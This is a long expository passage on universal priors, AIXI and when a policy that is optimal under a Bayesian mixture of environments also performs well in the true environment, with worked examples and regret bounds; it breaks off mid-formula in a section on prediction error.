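# Choosing a universal prior over environments: when the policy that is optimal under the prior does well in the true environment, and what simplicity contributes

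## What does it mean to be optimal under a prior over environments?

A prior over environments assigns a weight to each world an agent might be in, before the agent has observed anything. The idea comes from universal induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff founded in the 1960s and Marcus Hutter extended to action in 2000. Hutter's agent, AIXI, considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and follows the plan with the highest weighted average reward.

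A policy that gets the most reward on average across environments may still get little in the agent's actual environment. Saying when it does well there requires some terminology, most of which goes back to Hutter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents this terminology fully and carefully.

### Agent, environment and value

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as machines connected by two tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes but cannot access the other's working memory.

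The history is the full record so far:

h = a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜeₜ

A policy π is a rule giving the agent's next action for every possible history. It may randomise, in which case π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. An environment ν is a rule giving the probability of the next percept, ν(e | h, a), given the history and the action just taken. Together the two rules fix the probability of every history:

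P(h | π, ν) = π(a₁) ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

This setting does not assume, as much of the work on reinforcement learning does, that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The environment may react to something the agent did a million steps ago, hide most of its state, and contain traps, which are situations from which the agent cannot recover the value it could have had before.

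Since the interaction can go on forever, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a form that also keeps the total between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν) = E[(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]

This is the value of π in ν, the expected discounted reward. The factor 1 − γ scales it so that an agent with reward 1 at every step has value 1. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent needs to look. With γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 459 steps add at most 0.01 to the value. The value after a history h, written V(π, ν | h), is the same expectation for the rewards still to come.

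V*(ν) is the supremum of V(π, ν) over all policies π. Some policy attains it if there are finitely many actions and percepts and the rewards are bounded and discounted. The regret of π in ν is V*(ν) − V(π, ν), and π is ε-optimal in ν when its regret is at most ε.

Leike points out a catch in that last definition. A policy with no regret from the first step takes optimal actions after every history it can reach, but a policy that is ε-optimal from the first step may not be ε-optimal later. If it reaches some history with probability below ε, it can lose all the reward still available there and still count as ε-optimal at the start.

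### Averaging over environments

Suppose the agent knows only that its environment belongs to some countable class. Each member ν has a positive weight w(ν), and the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture ξ is the single environment that results from averaging the class with these weights:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summing over every ν in the class

The double bar indicates that the actions are inputs. Neither ν nor ξ assigns any probability to what the agent does.

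The prior assigns weights to whole environments. Suwandi (2026) notes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that applying the same weights afresh at every step would in general give a different model. Suppose a button always gives reward 1 in one environment and always gives reward 0 in another, and each environment has weight ½. Under ξ, the first press gives reward 1 with probability ½, and every later press gives the same reward as the first. With fresh weights at each step, every press would give reward 1 with probability ½ regardless of earlier results, so the agent would learn nothing from pressing the button.

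What the agent learns enters through Bayes' rule. After a history h the weight of ν becomes

w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

so environments that predicted the percepts well gain weight at the expense of those that did not. The agent's own actions are not evidence either way, because the policy contributes the same factor to the probability of the history in every environment.

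The first property of ξ that later arguments need is dominance. For every policy π, every event A and every ν in the class,

P(A | π, ξ) ≥ w(ν) P(A | π, ν)

The inequality holds because the other terms of the sum are all nonnegative, so dropping them cannot increase the sum. If w(ν) is 1/1000 and some event is certain in ν, then ξ gives that event a probability of at least 1/1000. This is only a lower bound, so ξ may give high probability to events that never happen in ν.

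The other property is linearity:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

The value of a policy in the mixture ξ is the weighted average of its values in the member environments. Hutter stated this without proof, and Leike later proved it as a lemma. It holds because the probability of each history under ξ is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the members, and an expectation is linear in the probabilities. After a history, the same equation holds with the updated weights.

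The same policy π appears in every term of that sum, so an agent cannot follow one policy in ν₁ and another in ν₂ until it has received percepts that distinguish them. The best value in the mixture can therefore be lower than the weighted average of the best values in each environment. Leike also proves this inequality, V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) V*(ν).

The Bayes regret of π is its regret averaged over the class, Σ w(ν) [V*(ν) − V(π, ν)]. The term Σ w(ν) V*(ν) does not depend on π, and by linearity the rest of the sum is −V(π, ξ), so maximising V(π, ξ) is equivalent to minimising Bayes regret.

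### An example with three doors

In an invented example small enough to compute by hand, an agent goes through one of three doors at the first step. The door locks behind it, and the agent then receives the same reward at every step. In environment ν₁, the reward is 1 behind the left door and 0 behind the right door. In ν₂, these two rewards are swapped. The reward behind the middle door is 0.8 in both environments. The prior gives weight 0.6 to ν₁ and 0.4 to ν₂.

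| Policy | Value in ν₁ | Value in ν₂ | Value in the mixture ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Right door | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Middle door | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

Choosing the middle door is the best policy for the mixture but only the second best in each of the two environments. Its regret is 0.2 in either one, because it gets 0.8 and an agent that knew the true environment in advance would get 1.

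The example has two environments but needs three policies. With only two policies, the one with the higher weighted average value must also have the higher value in at least one environment. Otherwise, the difference in value between it and the other policy would be zero or negative in each environment, and so would the weighted average of those differences. This is an elementary consequence of linearity rather than a published theorem.

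Whether a change in the weights changes the optimal policy depends on the payoffs. The middle door stays optimal for any w(ν₁) between 0.2 and 0.8. At w(ν₁) = 0.9, the left door has the highest expected payoff, 0.9, so the policy that is optimal for ξ is also optimal in ν₁ but earns nothing in ν₂.

The locks matter too. Without them, and with γ = 0.9, a policy that tries the left door and moves to the right one if the first reward is 0 still has value 1 in ν₁. In ν₂ it loses only the first step's reward, so its value is 0.9. Its value in the mixture is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, the highest of any policy. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because the average already includes the reward it can get by using what it learns. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes AIXI's exploration as implicit in the maximisation. A Bayes-optimal agent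 therefore explores only where, under the prior, the expected gain from exploring outweighs the expected loss of reward.

### Weights from program length

So far the weights could be anything. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects the choice of weights for an agent without prior knowledge to two old maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the observations, and Ockham that one should prefer the simplest. A prior can follow both by giving every environment some weight and simpler environments more.

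The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a reference machine U, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can simulate every other. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min {length of p : U(p) = x}

A very short program can output a million zeros, but almost certainly none can output the results of a million coin flips. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n − 20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million of those strings has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

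The number K(x) depends on the machine, though only to a limited extent. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course slides, writes the relation for any other machine T as

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c_T

This is because U can run T's programs once it has an interpreter for T, and the interpreter's length c_T does not depend on x. If T is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem.

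A constant number of bits can still change the weights by a large factor. An interpreter of 100 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. This does limited harm in prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable binary sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. They argue that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

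To extend K from strings to environments, list all the lower semicomputable ones, meaning those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below with ever better lower bounds. K(ν) is then the complexity of ν's number in the list, and the weights are

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of complexity 10 has weight 1/1024, and one of complexity 30 has a weight of about a billionth. The weights sum to less than 1 because the machine accepts only prefix-free programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in this class is a universal prior, and 2^(−K(ν)) is the standard example. We can also get an equivalent mixture, though not identical numbers, by feeding the machine random bits as its program and the agent's actions as input, then taking the probability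 that it outputs the percepts in question.

The list has to include semimeasures, which are environments whose probabilities for the next percept may sum to less than 1, because no algorithm can separate them from the rest. One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, with no reward afterwards, or as ignorance about what comes next. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) works out what each interpretation implies for an agent's values.

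### AIXI, and the sense in which it is optimal

AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ) when ξ is the universal mixture. Hutter arrived at it by taking the equations for an optimal agent in a known environment and putting ξ where the known environment had stood. In recursive form, the best value after a history h is

V*(ξ | h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ V*(ξ | hae)], summing over the percepts e

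where r is the reward contained in e. At its own moves the agent takes the maximum, and at the environment's moves it takes the average. AIXI chooses an action a that attains the maximum. The percepts update the weights inside ξ as the history grows, but they never cause a change of plan, because a policy already specifies what to do after every history that might occur.

More than one agent can fit the definition, because several actions may tie for the maximum and each reference machine gives a different ξ. Hutter suggests breaking ties by a fixed convention, such as taking the alphabetically first policy.

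According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights, but AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in each environment. The middle door in the example was optimal in this average sense. The same guarantee holds by definition for the optimal policy under any other weights, so it is no reason by itself to prefer the universal ones. It was once conjectured that AIXI would meet a much stronger standard and come to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this is false for some universal priors.

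### Three things that can be simple

Discussions of simplicity in this theory can slide between three quantities:

- K(ν), the complexity of the true environment. It fixes the weight w(ν), and so how much the true environment counts in the average.
- K(ξ), the complexity of the prior, considered as one object.
- K(π), the length of the shortest program that computes the policy, where such a program exists. For AIXI none does.

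The second may seem odd, since ξ averages over infinitely many environments, most of them very complex. But ξ is itself an environment. Leike and Hutter note that if the weights are lower semicomputable, ξ belongs to its own class, so it has a number in the list and a complexity like any other member. That complexity can be small because "list all environments and weight each by 2^(−K)" is a short recipe, just as "all the books of 400 pages" is a shorter description than the text of almost any such book.

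Universality also does not guarantee that K(ξ) is small. Leike and Hutter prove a lemma that mixing any lower semicomputable environment into a universal mixture, with rational proportions, gives another universal mixture. If half of the total weight goes to one very complex environment, the prior still covers everything but is no longer simple.

A second invented example separates all three. In environment ν, a lock has a secret code s of 1000 bits. At each step the agent enters a code and receives reward 1 if it is s and 0 otherwise. For most codes, K(ν) is around 1000, because any description of ν also describes s. Let ξ be the mixture of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such locks with equal weights. A few lines of program and the number 1000 are enough to describe ξ, so K(ξ) is far smaller than K(ν) for nearly every lock ν in the mixture.

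An agent that knew s would enter it every time, and a program for that policy also needs about 1000 bits. Under the mixture, every untried code is equally likely to be right, so trying the codes in numerical order until one works is optimal. This policy has a tiny K(π). Any other order without repetitions does equally well, but some of those orders have no short description. A simple prior can therefore have optimal policies of very different complexity.

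All these policies are optimal in the mixture ξ, where each has a value of about 100 × 2^(−1000) with γ = 0.99. Nearly all of them earn almost nothing in the true environment, although a value of 1 is achievable there.

### Two questions

Transfer will mean the step from "near-optimal in ξ" to "near-optimal in the true environment ν". Suppose V(π, ξ) is within ε of V*(ξ). Under what conditions is V(π, ν) close to V*(ν), and how close? Linearity gives an equation relating a policy's value in ξ to its value in ν, and dominance gives an inequality. The three-doors example shows that even ε = 0 does not guarantee transfer without further conditions.

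The other question is how simplicity affects transfer, which must be asked separately for each of the three quantities. A small K(ν) is clearly useful because it gives the true environment a large weight in the average that the agent maximises. The benefit of a small K(ξ) is much less clear, because K(ξ) does not appear in the formula for V(π, ξ).

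## When does near-optimality in the prior carry over to the true environment?

A universal mixture dominates every computable environment, which is enough for prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable binary sequence, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Dominance is not enough for an agent that acts, as an example with two environments and a single choice shows.

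### Heaven and hell

The example comes from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 paper introducing AIXI. An agent has two actions, a and b, and only its first choice matters. In environment ν₁, a leads to heaven, with reward 1 at every later step, and b leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. In ν₂, a leads to hell and b to heaven. If the first reward follows the same rule, V*(ν₁) = V*(ν₂) = 1.

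The agent sees nothing before it chooses, so it cannot behave differently in the two environments. If it chooses a with probability p, its value is p in ν₁ and 1 − p in ν₂, so its two regrets always add up to 1. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of ½ in each environment, and any other policy has a larger regret in one of them.

Now let the prior give weight 0.9 to ν₁ and 0.1 to ν₂. In the mixture ξ, a has value 0.9 and b has value 0.1, so choosing a is exactly optimal for ξ. If ν₂ is the true environment, this policy has regret 1, the largest possible, even though ξ dominates ν₂, since ξ gives every event at least a tenth of the probability that ν₂ does.

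Because rewards are never negative, dominance implies

V(π, ξ) ≥ w(ν) V(π, ν)

This means a policy that is excellent in ν cannot be nearly worthless in ξ unless w(ν) is small. Transfer requires the converse, that a policy with a high value in ξ also has a high value in ν. Choosing action a has a high value in ξ only because of the rewards in ν₁.

Applying dominance to the reward the agent misses, instead of the reward it gets, gives an inequality in the right direction:

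1 − V(π, ξ) ≥ w(ν) [1 − V(π, ν)]

If π has value 0.999 in the mixture and ν has weight 0.1, then π has value at least 0.99 in ν. But few mixtures allow a value so close to 1, because in many environments no agent can get much reward. We can fix this by measuring the agent's loss in each environment ρ from the best possible value there, V*(ρ), rather than from 1.

Caution does not help an agent in the heaven-and-hell example. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that first rules out every action that would be disastrous in some environment of its class. Both actions in the example meet that condition, so the agent would rule out both and then have to reconsider them. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general environments.

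### A bound from Bayes regret

Define

Δ = Σ w(ρ) V*(ρ) − V*(ξ), summing over every ρ in the class

**The Bayes-regret bound.** If V(π, ξ) ≥ V*(ξ) − ε, then for every ν in the class

V*(ν) − V(π, ν) ≤ (ε + Δ) / w(ν)

The proof takes four steps.

1. The regret of π is never negative in any environment, so its weighted regret in ν alone is at most the weighted sum over the class: w(ν) [V*(ν) − V(π, ν)] ≤ Σ w(ρ) [V*(ρ) − V(π, ρ)].
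2. By linearity, the right-hand side equals Σ w(ρ) V*(ρ) − V(π, ξ).
3. Since π is ε-optimal in ξ, this is at most Σ w(ρ) V*(ρ) − V*(ξ) + ε, which is Δ + ε.
4. Dividing by w(ν) gives the bound.

Hutter proved a lemma of this form, the "value difference relation", for policies that are exactly optimal in ξ (*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, 2002). The version with ε is an elementary extension.

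Since maximising V(π, ξ) minimises Bayes regret, Δ is the smallest Bayes regret that any policy can achieve. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding decomposition for environments with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps. It compares the agent with two oracles, the first of which knows the true environment and the second only the prior. In the notation used here, the agent's expected loss relative to the first oracle is ε + Δ, where ε is the agent's expected loss relative to the second oracle and Δ is the second oracle's expected loss relative to the first. Better planning can reduce ε to zero, but it cannot reduce Δ, which comes from not knowing the environment.

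In heaven and hell with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average of the best values is 1 and V*(ξ) is 0.9, so Δ = 0.1. For an agent that chooses a, the bound gives:

- in the light environment ν₂, a regret of at most 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the true regret
- in the heavy environment ν₁, a regret of at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, while the true regret is 0

The difference comes from step 1, which drops the regret in all the other environments, so the bound is exact only when all the regret is in ν. Here it is all in ν₂. The bound therefore allows for the worst case, in which the true environment is the one the agent does badly in so that it can do well in the others.

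By Markov's inequality, the environments in which π has regret t or more have total weight at most (ε + Δ)/t. If ε + Δ = 0.01, environments with regret of 0.1 or more make up at most a tenth of the weight. This may reassure a designer who believes the prior, but it doesn't help an agent whose true environment is one of those environments.

### When is Δ small?

Δ is small exactly when one policy does well across most of the prior's weight. If some policy has regret of at most 0.01 in environments that make up 99% of the weight, its Bayes regret is below 0.02, because its regret in the rest is at most 1. Δ is no larger than this Bayes regret. Conversely, if Δ is 0.0001, then by Markov's inequality the policy that is optimal for ξ has regret of 0.01 or more only in environments that make up at most 1% of the weight.

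It is not enough for each environment to have its own good policy, because these policies can conflict. In the heaven and hell example, each environment has a perfect policy, but the two policies require different first actions. The earlier example with three doors has a milder version of this problem. The middle door falls 0.2 short of the best value in each environment, so Δ = 0.2. Without the locks, Δ is 0.4 × (1 − γ), which is 0.04 when γ = 0.9 and goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

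Δ can also be large without traps. The lock with a secret code of 1000 bits has no trap, since an agent can try another code after any mistake, yet Δ is almost exactly 1. The agent could eventually learn the code, but doing so would take far longer than the period over which its rewards matter.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for finitely many environments with finitely many states, the largest Δ over all priors equals the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the same equality under technical conditions. In the heaven and hell example, Δ is the smaller of the two weights, so it is largest at equal weights, where it equals ½. This is also the worst-case regret of the coin toss.

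A designer could avoid the division by w(ν) by dropping the fixed prior and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. That worst case bounds the policy's regret in every environment of the class, whatever the environment's weight. This can work well for a small class. In the experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues, such policies were more robust than policies that are optimal for a uniform prior. The approach offers little for the class of all computable environments, because that class contains heaven and hell, and so no policy can guarantee a regret below ½ in every environment.

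The same pair of environments limits the Bayes-regret bound itself. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that a universal prior gives to the two environments. Every policy has regrets in them that add up to 1, so every policy has Bayes regret of at least the smaller of w₁ and w₂, and therefore

Δ ≥ min(w₁, w₂)

For any environment ν that weighs no more than this, the bound (ε + Δ)/w(ν) is at least 1. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Suppose both environments of the pair have complexity of at most 30 bits. With the weights 2^(−K), the bound then gives no information at the first step for any environment of 30 bits or more. This is an elementary argument, not a published theorem, and it shows only that this bound cannot establish transfer to those environments. The agent may still do well in many of them.

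A large weight can make up for a large Δ, so dominance alone does give some transfer, but only to an environment that the agent already considers more likely than all the others together. The policy that is best for ν has no regret in ν and at most 1 elsewhere, so Δ is at most 1 − w(ν). For a policy that is exactly optimal in ξ, the bound is then at most (1 − w(ν))/w(ν), which is below 1 only if ν has more than half of the weight. With half or less, the heaven and hell example shows that the regret can be 1.

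### The self-optimizing theorem

At a fixed horizon, Δ may be too large to be useful, but it can shrink as the horizon grows. Hutter's 2002 theorem concerns the limit of long horizons. It considers an agent that lives for m steps and aims to maximise its average reward, with one policy for each m. The sequence of policies is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the average reward approaches the best possible average as m grows.

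Hutter proved that if any sequence of policies is self-optimizing for a countable class of environments, then the sequence of ξ-optimal policies is too, for every choice of positive weights. The existence of a self-optimizing sequence is also necessary, since the ξ-optimal policies cannot succeed in a class where no policies do.

The proof adds a limit to the Bayes-regret bound. It tracks the Bayes regret of the self-optimizing sequence that the theorem assumes exists as m grows.

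1. For any small number η, some finite set of environments carries all but η of the prior's weight. Once m is large enough, the regret in each of these finitely many environments is below η. The remaining environments contribute at most η, because their regret is at most 1. The Bayes regret is then below 2η, so it goes to zero.
2. The ξ-optimal policy has the smallest Bayes regret of all policies, so its Bayes regret, which is Δ, also goes to zero.
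3. The regret of the ξ-optimal policy in ν is at most Δ/w(ν). Since w(ν) is a fixed positive number, this goes to zero too.

The weights affect how soon the agent gets close to the limit, but not the limit itself. If the comparison policies have regret at most f(m) in every environment, the ξ-optimal policy has regret at most f(m)/w(ν) in ν. With the universal weights, 1/w(ν) is 2^K(ν), which is very large for all but the simplest environments. If the class is infinite, there may also be no common rate f(m), because step 1 relies on convergence in each environment separately.

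Hutter gives the class of ergodic Markov decision processes as an example that meets the condition. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. The heaven and hell example does not meet the condition, because no policy can guarantee more than half of the best possible average reward, however long it runs.

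Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards, which follows a single policy through time and compares values after a history h. The bound has the same form, with the updated weight w(ν | h) in place of w(ν). This weight changes as the agent learns, and if it approached zero, dividing by it could undo the convergence. To rule this out, Hutter considers the ratio w(ν)/w(ν | h), which starts at 1. When ν is the true environment, the expected next value of the ratio is never above its present value. A nonnegative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight of the true environment stays away from zero. By a standard inequality for such quantities, the probability that this weight ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most 1/10.

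The discounted version's condition is easy to satisfy. The heaven-and-hell environment meets it trivially, because after the first step every policy is optimal for the remaining rewards. In hell, for example, every policy has a value of 0. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about guarantees on later errors, noting that an agent that destroys itself makes no more of them. Results about regret after a history therefore need some assurance that the history itself did not ruin the agent.

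### The same step in learning theory

Learning theorists often bound the Bayes regret first, then divide by each hypothesis's prior weight to bound the regret under that hypothesis. The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* contains a theorem close to Hutter's. The section defines a countable class of environments as learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret in every environment in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. If a class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior that gives every environment in it positive weight will learn it.

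The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the Bayes-optimal policies had regret of at least ε in some environment ν for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1. Their Bayes regret at those values would be at least w(ν)ε. But the Bayes regret of the family that learns the class goes to zero, so at those values, for γ close enough to 1, it would be lower than that of the Bayes-optimal policies, which is impossible.

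Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, study posterior sampling, an algorithm that is not Bayes-optimal. At the start of each fixed-length episode, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and follows the optimal policy for that environment until the episode ends. They show that the expected total regret under the prior grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the expected regret per step tends to zero.

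Their appendix then considers an environment that does not come from the prior. For any family of environments with positive prior probability, the expected regret within the family is at most the expected regret over the whole prior divided by the family's probability. They use families because a single environment has probability zero under a continuous prior. Pooling can also help with a countable class, because the weights of members that behave identically add up, and the sum can replace w(ν) in the bound.

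This step introduces a factor of 1/w(ν), which is easy to miss in an asymptotic statement. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* stresses that its Bayesian analysis relies on access to the true prior, the distribution from which the environment is actually drawn. When a designer picks the prior for other reasons, the true environment need not be a typical draw from it, and 1/w(ν) measures how atypical it may be.

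### Overrating and underrating

We divide by w(ν) because we allow for the worst case in the rest of the class. We can avoid the division if we know more about how ξ compares with ν. Let π*ν be a policy that is optimal in ν. We say that ξ overrates a policy when the policy's value is higher in ξ than in ν, and underrates it when the value is lower in ξ.

**The rating condition.** Suppose that π is ε-optimal in ξ, that ξ overrates π by at most δ1, and that ξ underrates π*ν by at most δ2:

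V(π, ξ) − V(π, ν) ≤ δ1

V(π*ν, ν) − V(π*ν, ξ) ≤ δ2

Then π is (ε + δ1 + δ2)-optimal in ν.

The proof is a chain of inequalities:

V(π, ν) ≥ V(π, ξ) − δ1

≥ V*(ξ) − ε − δ1

≥ V(π*ν, ξ) − ε − δ1

≥ V(π*ν, ν) − δ2 − ε − δ1

The last line is V*(ν) − (ε + δ1 + δ2). The third line holds because no policy, including π*ν, has a higher value in ξ than V*(ξ). This too is an elementary argument rather than a published theorem. It doesn't use the weights or linearity, so it would hold for any single environment ξ that the agent plans with.

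The condition concerns only two policies, π and π*ν. The mixture ξ may be wildly wrong about every other policy, as long as its errors don't make the agent choose one of those policies. Errors about π and π*ν are also harmless when they are equal. For example, if ξ overestimates the value of both by 0.3, then δ1 is 0.3 and δ2 can be −0.3, so they cancel.

One way to satisfy both halves is for ξ and ν to assign nearly the same probabilities to events. If the probabilities of every event differ by at most δ under each of the two policies, then each policy's values under ξ and ν also differ by at most δ, because values lie between 0 and 1. The regret is then at most ε + 2δ.

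The table below compares the two results on the examples so far, for the policy that is optimal in ξ. Where several policies are optimal in the true environment, π*ν is the one with the highest value in ξ. For the unlocked doors, γ = 0.9.

| True environment and its weight | True regret | Bayes-regret bound | Overrating of π | Underrating of π*ν | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven and hell, ν₁ (0.9) | 0 | 0.11 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
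| Heaven and hell, ν₂ (0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Locked doors, ν₁ (0.6) | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Locked doors, ν₂ (0.4) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unlocked doors, ν₁ (0.6) | 0 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Unlocked doors, ν₂ (0.4) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Neither result is always the sharper one. In the heaven and hell example, the rating condition is exact for the heavy environment, where the two errors cancel, and useless for the light one. In the locked doors example, the mixture values the middle door at exactly 0.8, which is what the agent gets in either environment. The agent still has a regret of 0.2, entirely because the mixture underrates a door that the agent never opens.

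Bayes regret can be split in a similar way. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits that split to Russo and Van Roy's 2014 work on bandits, problems where the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. The two terms are the expected amounts by which the agent, given its current beliefs, underrates the best policy and overrates the policy it follows. Both are averages over environments drawn from the prior, whereas the rating condition is about one given environment.

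### What experience can correct

Both halves of the condition also make sense after a history h, with every value conditional on h and π near-optimal from that point on. As the history grows, the agent gets evidence about the value of its own policy. Leike proves that when the agent follows π in ν and h is the resulting history, the difference V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, ν | h) goes to zero with probability 1, so δ1 shrinks.

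This works because ξ dominates ν, meaning that the probability ξ gives to the percepts so far is never less than w(ν) times the probability ν gives them. If ξ kept making worse predictions than ν, its probability would eventually fall below this bound. The total expected shortfall of ξ's predictions relative to ν's is therefore at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, which is about 10 bits for a weight of 1/1000. Because this total is finite, the agent eventually predicts the consequences of its own policy almost as well as if it knew ν.

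Nothing similar holds for δ2. Suppose two environments agree on everything that can happen while the agent follows π and differ only after other actions. Each percept then has the same probability in both, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. Their relative weight stays at its prior value for as long as the agent follows π.

In the doors example, if the middle door stays unlocked and the other two lock behind the agent, then at every step the agent can stay in the middle, for a value of 0.8, or go left, for an expected value of 0.6. It stays, and because the reward of 0.8 is equally likely in ν₁ and ν₂, the weights remain 0.6 and 0.4. After a million steps in ν₁, the overrating is still 0, the underrating of the left door 0.4 and the regret 0.2. Staying is optimal under the agent's beliefs, because going left carries a 40% risk of losing everything. A dogmatic prior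 is an extreme case, in which every departure from one policy has a value close to zero.

Leike and Hutter likewise say that AIXI learns the value of its own actions but generally not the value of actions it does not take. Osband and colleagues treat the difficulty as a problem of proof technique. Regret depends on the optimal policy, which the agent does not observe, and for many algorithms there is no clean way to relate that policy to what the agent does observe.

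Posterior sampling uses a symmetry to remove the unknown optimum from the expected regret. Given the history, the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one, so the best values in the two environments are equal in expectation. The expected regret then depends only on the difference between the followed policy's value in the sampled environment and in the true one, which experience can reduce. But the symmetry holds only if the true environment is drawn from the prior. For one particular environment, Osband and colleagues again have to divide by its prior probability.

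Sunehag and Hutter attack the underrating directly, with optimism. Their agent plans with several mixtures and follows the policy that has the highest value in any of them. They assume that each mixture dominates the true environment and that at least one is optimistic, meaning that its best value is at least V*(ν). If the agent chooses π because of its value in some mixture ξ′, that value is then at least V*(ν), and so

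V*(ν) − V(π, ν) ≤ V(π, ξ′) − V(π, ν)

The regret is at most the amount by which the agent overrates the policy it follows, and the agent tests its estimate by following that policy. In the doors example, an optimist would go through the left door to find out whether the reward is there. This would remove its regret in ν₁ but leave it with nothing in ν₂. Optimism trades the risk of missing a good policy for the risk of entering a trap, and Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that it cannot prevent disaster.

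### What each condition demands of the designer

To use the Bayes-regret bound, a designer needs a class that contains the true environment and a prior that gives that environment a weight well above Δ. Because Δ depends only on the prior, the designer can study it without knowing which environment is true. Keeping Δ small means choosing a class in which one policy does well in almost every environment, with few traps that come without warning and little that takes too long to learn. Most work on regret gets this by assumption. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most known regret bounds either assume an environment without traps or divide the agent's life into episodes.

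Kosoy derives a bound without either assumption by letting the agent occasionally delegate an action to an external advisor. The result covers finitely many hypotheses, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The advisor provides information about a dangerous action before the agent takes it, which is missing in heaven and hell. A designer who cannot remove the traps from the class may therefore be able to lower Δ by adding a source of such information.

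The rating condition is weaker in one respect, because it can hold even when the weight of ν is tiny. But the designer has to know that the mixture does not greatly undervalue the best policy for the true environment. Dominance gives only V(π*ν, ξ) ≥ w(ν) V*(ν), so when w(ν) is tiny, the mixture may underrate that policy by almost its whole value. The designer can rely on experience to make δ1 small, but a small δ2 has to come from the prior itself or from more exploration than is worthwhile under the prior.

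## How much does each bit of complexity in the true environment cost?

The universal weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), so dividing by w(ν) in the Bayes-regret bound is the same as multiplying by 2^K(ν). Each extra bit in the shortest description of the true environment therefore doubles the regret bound. In prediction, an extra bit adds only a constant to the error bound.

### The price in prediction

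Suppose a computable probability distribution ν generates a sequence of symbols, and a predictor uses the mixture ξ to give each possible next symbol a probability. The squared error at a step is the squared difference between this probability and the true one, summed over the possible symbols. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these errors is finite, even over an infinite sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state the bound as

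K(ν) ln 2

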